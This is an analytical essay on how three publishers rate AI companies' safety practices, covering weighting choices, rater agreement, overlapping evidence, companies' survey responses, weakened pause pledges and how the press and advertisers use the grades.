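The institute's panel seems to have disagreed with SaferAI on at least one criterion, the policy on pausing development. SaferAI gave Meta 90% and Google DeepMind 10%, while the panel said that no framework was specific enough about the conditions for a pause. The difference on this criterion accounts for 2.6 points of Meta's 4-point overall lead over Google DeepMind. A reviewer who thought Meta's policy was as weak as Google DeepMind's would therefore have reduced the lead to 1.4 points without changing any weights.

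The two publishers also measure different things. SaferAI rates how fully a framework covers each criterion, whereas the institute's grades reflect how confident a reviewer is that the framework would prevent a catastrophe, with a D meaning low confidence. A reviewer who thinks none of the three frameworks would prevent a catastrophe has little reason to grade them differently, even if Meta's is more detailed.

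Even the same rater can score the same document differently at different times. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in both June 2025 and March 2026, using nearly the same criteria:

| | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 26% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 40% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 49% |
| Overall | 36% | 34% |

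Stelling and colleagues say that they rescored companies whose frameworks had changed and checked the others for consistency, which may explain the revisions. A two-point drop is small but larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Meta's over Google DeepMind in the March results.

AI safety ratings could plausibly have a rater effect like the one in sustainability ratings, with a favourable impression of a company in one area carrying over to another. Each of the institute's reviewers may grade the same company in several domains, and one SaferAI researcher did the first scoring of three of the four dimensions. The published figures can't show whether the effect occurred.

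### When agreement is not confirmation

Semafor wrote that SaferAI's report "aligns with" the Future of Life Institute's, but didn't mention that the institute had used SaferAI's assessment for one of the six domains in its own report. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as evidence in the Existential Safety domain.

This continued in 2026. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers did all the scoring. The Institute still used AI Lab Watch's research list, adding newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, these two sources would inform about 21% of the overall grade, a sixth through the frameworks indicators and a twenty-fourth through the research list.

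The overlap did not create the agreement of July 2025, however. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute's scores for the five companies would have been:

| | All six domains | Without Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The order stays the same, and so does the correlation of 0.6 with SaferAI's ranking.

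All three publishers also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves, a broader overlap that is harder to remove. A company that described its precautions too favourably could score higher in all three ratings. Anthropic's three first places are therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. Anthropic may be the most careful of the five companies, or it may document its work best, and readers can't fully tell which from the ratings. Tests by outsiders, such as FAR.AI's attacks on models, are more independent because they don't rely on the company's account.

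Two ratings can also agree for unrelated reasons. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both put Meta ahead of xAI. In SaferAI's rating, Meta's advantage came mostly from risk identification, where it scored 33% and xAI 5%. In AI Lab Watch, 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points came from publishing safety research. Without that category, Meta would have had 0.7 points and xAI 2.9. AI Lab Watch's ranking therefore doesn't support SaferAI's view that Meta had the better framework.

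### One scorecard under three rules

Publishers also disagree about how to combine scores, and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard can show how much this matters. The table below converts the scorecard's domain letters into GPA values and combines them in three ways. The first counts the six domains equally. The second weights each domain by its number of indicators, as if all 37 counted the same. The third gives each company the grade of its weakest domain.

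| | Published score | Equal domains | Equal indicators | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.68 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.19 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.10 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.06 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.84 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.49 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.36 | F |
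| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 | F |

The first two rules rank the companies in the same order. Counting indicators equally raises every company's average because it reduces the weight of Existential Safety, every company's worst domain, from 17% to 11%. The weight of Information Sharing, which has ten indicators, rises to 27%.

The weakest-domain rule changes the result much more. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first place and six companies tie for last with an F, so the rule separates only 20 of the 36 possible pairs. All six failed on existential safety, so someone who believes that a company building superintelligence must have a plan for controlling it might accept this result. But the rule gives Meta the same grade as Mistral, although Meta did better in the other five domains.

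Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's, but both averages of the letters put Alibaba Cloud ahead. The two companies have the same letters in every domain except governance, where Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Rounding down therefore takes more off Z.ai's scores, about 1.9 points in total across the six domains, compared with 1.1 for Alibaba Cloud.

Most of the ranking would stay the same under any choice of domain weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than that of any company ranked below it, so no set of weights can reverse the order of these companies. Judging by the letters alone, the order is equally fixed for 31 of the 36 pairs of companies.

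The five exceptions are the comparisons of Meta with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and of xAI with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. For example, Meta would lose fourth place to Alibaba Cloud if Current Harms had more than about 39% of the total weight and the other domains split the rest equally.

OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment, although both have a C+, so a publisher that gave risk assessment almost all the weight would rank OpenAI first.

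These results fit the finding that weights explain little of the disagreement between sustainability ratings. Weights matter less when companies that do well in one domain also do well in the others. A company's grades may be similar across domains because companies that are careful in one domain tend to be careful in others, or because a reviewer's general impression of a company affects every grade.

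### Which checks the raters publish

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends two related tests for such ratings. An uncertainty analysis recalculates the index with other reasonable choices, such as different indicators, weights or ways of averaging, and shows how much the ranks change. A sensitivity analysis then identifies which of those choices changes the ranks most.

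Publishers that use human raters should have two people score the same items independently, then report how often they agree and how much of that agreement could be due to chance.

The three publishers' descriptions of their methods cover these checks as follows:

| | Weights made public | Tests of other weights or rules | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Equal domains; reviewers choose the weights within them | A remark in 2024 that dropping a bonus for smaller companies did not change the ranking | Not reported; individual grades are confidential |
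| SaferAI | All | None described | Researchers discussed scores until few disagreements were left; no rate reported |
| AI Lab Watch | Categories | None described | One rater |

MLCommons, which grades models instead of companies, does calculate an error band for each score.

SaferAI's omission is the easiest to fix, because anyone can run the test with its published scores. In the March 2026 results, Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than one point. If SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from 25% to about 33% and split the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. SaferAI could have noted beside the ranking that Meta's lead depends on a fairly small choice about weights. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about individual scores. They could show how often by publishing the first researcher's scores beside the final ones.

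Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights "largely judgment calls". He weights each criterion by how much it reveals about a company as well as how important it is for safety. This is reasonable for comparing companies, but an important precaution can get a low weight because outsiders can't observe it well. A second rater could disagree with him about how important a criterion is or how much it reveals, and his single weight for each criterion would not show which.

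Readers can only partly check whether the Future of Life Institute's reviewers agreed with each other. In July 2025 the institute printed each company's average score in each domain, and seven of the 42 averages were exactly zero. An F is worth zero and is the lowest grade, so every reviewer must have given an F in those seven cases, four of which were DeepSeek's. In July 2026 the institute printed only letter grades for the domains, so readers can no longer make even this check.

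## Who uses the grades and whether companies respond

An imprecise rating can still do good if it makes companies more careful, which is what the publishers hope for. The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was to "incentivize responsible AI development". A comment in the institute's press release for that edition described such indices as a way to hold companies to their commitments and encourage competitors to copy good practices. Stelling and colleagues expect companies to respond mainly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them.

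A grade can improve safety only if someone whose opinion the company values sees it and the company would rather improve than keep a bad grade. The company also has to change what it does, because new wording alone would raise the grade without making anyone safer.

### Answering the survey

The best evidence that companies care about their grades is that more of them now answer the institute's survey, though no law requires them to. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first, that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that the answers showed the companies cared. He may be right about the internal discussions, but he has an interest in saying so and outsiders can't check.

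The five companies that answered the survey in July 2026 all have higher grades than the four that didn't. Answering adds too little to the overall score to explain this. Companies with safety work to report are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The pressure therefore seems weakest on the companies with the most to improve. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a survey response, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

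xAI had answered before but did not in 2026, the first time it had failed to respond since the first edition. Its overall score fell by 0.52 between December and July, far more than the missing survey can explain. Nobody has said publicly why xAI stopped. A company that expects a bad grade may decide that it has little to gain by helping the grader, in which case a harsh rating could reduce the amount of information available for the next one.

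### What companies say about their grades

Companies' public replies are mostly short and general. When the December 2025 edition came out, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent what looked like an automated message, "Legacy media lies". The other six companies did not immediately respond. OpenAI later said that it tests its models rigorously and shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards, The American Bazaar reported.

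In these replies, no company mentioned a particular indicator or promised a change. Mistral engaged more directly in July 2026, when it complained to Axios that the index penalises open models and told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing AI. Google DeepMind had made a similar objection to SaferAI's 2025 ratings.

Press statements are weak evidence of whether a company takes its grade seriously, and changes in policy are a better guide. A company might take its grade seriously but prefer to say nothing, or ignore it and still praise its own testing.

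### Policies that appeared

Since July 2025, the index has given companies a reason to publish their whistleblowing policies. At that time, OpenAI was the only one that had, according to the Future of Life Institute. By July 2026, Anthropic had published one too, and Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details in the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. One more published policy in a year is a small gain, but the survey also revealed information that wasn't public.

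Meta is the most promising case of a company responding to its grades. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and was the only company in both whose overall score improved. Its safety framework now has more detail on how it identifies and models risks, its rewards for finding flaws cover catastrophic risks, and it answered the survey. Its grades rose in four of the six domains but fell in current harms, where reviewers cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict.

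This is roughly what a response to the ratings would look like, but Meta also faced new laws in the same period and has not said publicly that the grades influenced it.

The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that Z.ai intended to write a plan for existential risks. Seven months later, Z.ai still had an F in that domain and, after four editions of the institute's index, had not published a safety framework.

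### Pledges that weakened

The strongest evidence against the theory is that the companies with the best grades have retreated from their most demanding promise. Several companies had pledged in their safety frameworks to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, whatever their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges.

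| | Safety Frameworks grade, December 2025 | July 2026 | What reviewers said about the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | It replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | It left room to adjust requirements to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | It in effect voided the commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | D+ | C- | It backslid |

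Two of the four grades rose, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Anthropic's rise is the most surprising, because one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also found its framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and risk tiers, an officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews. Pausing is only part of one of the domain's four indicators, so these strengths could offset the lost pledge. The panel had also changed slightly between the editions.

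Some of the four companies may have weakened their pledges before December, so the earlier grades may already reflect this. Anthropic weakened its pledge after December, and its overall score barely changed.

The grades in SaferAI's March 2026 table are for the older policy, so they don't show the change either. A reader who saw only the grades would not have learned that the industry leader had dropped a central commitment, although the reports and the news covered it, and Axios put the retreat in its headline.

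The companies' argument for what they did is that if one developer stops and its rivals continue, the world may be no safer, and the most cautious company will have lost its influence. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

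This argument is a reasonable case against a unilateral pledge, and it also explains why rankings put so little pressure on companies here. A company looks bad in a ranking when it falls behind its competitors, but if the leading companies all weaken the same promise, their order stays the same. Only grades against a fixed standard could show the change, and the institute's grades mostly did not show it.

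### What revised frameworks did to the scores

SaferAI scores every commitment separately, so it can trace the effect of weaker wording more precisely. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their assessment.

In its February 2025 policy, xAI promised that outside testers would check its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, xAI says only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and that it may give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, external audit, escalation and information sharing.

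Google DeepMind's new version no longer names the three internal councils that review safety decisions and refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". It dropped a concrete example, a doubling in the pace of AI research, from its definition of a dangerous level of research ability. It now lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. These changes lowered its scores for risk tolerance, thresholds, monitoring and advisory bodies.

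SaferAI's ratings of June 2025 allow a before-and-after comparison, with Anthropic's unrevised policy as a control. The middle columns average two dimensions each.

| | Edition | Identification and analysis | Treatment and governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | June 2025 | 18 | 20.5 | 19% |
| | March 2026 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | June 2025 | 24 | 19.5 | 22% |
| | March 2026 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 20% |
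| Anthropic (no revision) | June 2025 | 27 | 44 | 36% |
| | March 2026 | 23.5 | 45 | 34% |

xAI's score for treatment and governance fell by almost half, far more than Anthropic's moved without any revision. These are the dimensions that contain the criteria on outside checks and escalation. But xAI's overall score fell by only three points, because its score for identifying risks rose from 5% to 22%. If that score had not risen, its total would have been about 12%.

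Google DeepMind's overall score fell by about as much as Anthropic's, so it's impossible to tell from the totals whether its revision mattered. Stelling and colleagues found the weaker commitments by comparing the two documents line by line.

They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves, or may learn that an earlier promise was a mistake. They therefore recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its unilateral pause, so critics can respond to its reasoning even if they think the decision was wrong. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their changes.

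### The law's share of the credit

A company that improves its framework may be responding to a law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give theirs to the AI Office. Five American companies published fuller frameworks, which the institute itself links to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe.

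The same index grades all nine companies, but the four without a published framework are Chinese or French, which fits that explanation. Dates alone don't show why a company published a policy, because companies may also prepare for laws that are not yet in force. A policy published now could be a response to New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

Survey answers are the clearest effect of the ratings alone, because no regulator asks for them. It is less clear whether ratings led companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and the frameworks probably resulted more from the Seoul summit and legislation than from any grade. Ratings may still influence how a company meets vague legal requirements, because SaferAI's suggestions for each criterion are more specific than a general legal duty to describe an approach to risk.

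Tegmark himself told Fortune (2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out products ahead of their competitors, and he blamed the lack of regulation. If he is right, the grades may do more good by persuading legislators than by shaming companies. The institute also uses them this way. When it announced the December 2025 grades, it complained that AI companies were still lobbying against binding safety standards.

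### From scorecard to headline

News coverage spreads the grades but often changes their meaning. A caption in The Independent's story on the December 2025 edition of the index referred to the rating of apps like ChatGPT and Gemini, although the panel had graded companies. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* described the index as an audit that leading AI tools had failed, but tests of the tools themselves were only a small part of the evidence.

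Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, overstated Anthropic's C+ by calling the company the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The panel gave Anthropic the best grade of the nine companies but judged its efforts against existential risk "entirely inadequate".

Even careful news agencies can misreport the results. An AFP story published by NDTV put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their places on the scorecard, although it had already said that xAI was seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek. It also said that all nine companies were failing on existential safety, but the scorecard gave the top three a D or D+.

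### Buyers and advertisers

Some business advice goes further and treats the index as a guide to suppliers. Enterprise DNA recommended the July 2026 edition to executives deciding which AI vendors to trust with their operations and customer data. The index is a poor guide to which vendors will protect customer data, because only one of its 37 indicators covers user privacy and none directly measures a company's own security.

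eWeek gives better advice. It recommends the index for judging how a vendor is governed, and tells buyers to ask separately for current test results, independent testing where it exists, plans for handling incidents and explanations of any major change to safety commitments. The last request is useful because the grades themselves can hide such changes.

AILuminate's grades do describe products, so companies have more reason to advertise them. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* set out what they may say:

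- They may publicise only official results that MLCommons has published, never a practice test.
- They must name the system, the benchmark, its version and the language, and give the date on which they retrieved the result.
- They may compare a grade only with AILuminate grades from the same version and language.
- They may not suggest that MLCommons endorses the company or its product.

Under these rules, a developer can't rerun the practice test until it gets a good result and then advertise that result, or compare its English grade with a competitor's French one. A company may combine several AILuminate grades into its own figure if it cites each grade, explains the method and does not present the result as official.

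But an advertiser may state only the overall grade, so it can tell customers that its chatbot is Very Good without mentioning its Poor grade for weapons, or that the overall grade is relative to small models that anyone can download. MLCommons could fix this by requiring advertisers to state the lowest hazard grade beside the overall one.

### Writing to the rubric

SaferAI publishes its criteria, weights and suggestions, so a company could hire someone to write the sentences that earn marks. This would work less well with the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also look at a company's record.

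There is little sign that companies are doing this yet. If they were, the frameworks they revised after SaferAI's June 2025 ratings would probably score higher, but xAI's and Google DeepMind's scored lower. OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, included a team to look for new kinds of risk. Its current framework doesn't, although SaferAI has a criterion for unknown risks and no company scores above 10% on it. xAI's gain in risk identification could be an exception, but the text doesn't show whether the better description of risks came from better work.

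The danger could grow if more depends on the scores. So far there seems to be no public example of a regulator, investor or insurer basing a decision on one of these grades. Stelling and colleagues hope regulators will use their assessment to find gaps in frameworks and investors will use it to judge their exposure to AI risks. The Future of Life Institute has asked regulators how to make its index more useful to them.

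SaferAI's criterion-by-criterion scores may be the most useful to a regulator, because they show which promises are firm enough to enforce. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If xAI had kept its February 2025 wording, failing to notify law enforcement immediately might have counted as one. The August wording says only that xAI "may" notify them, so the same failure would be hard to call a violation.
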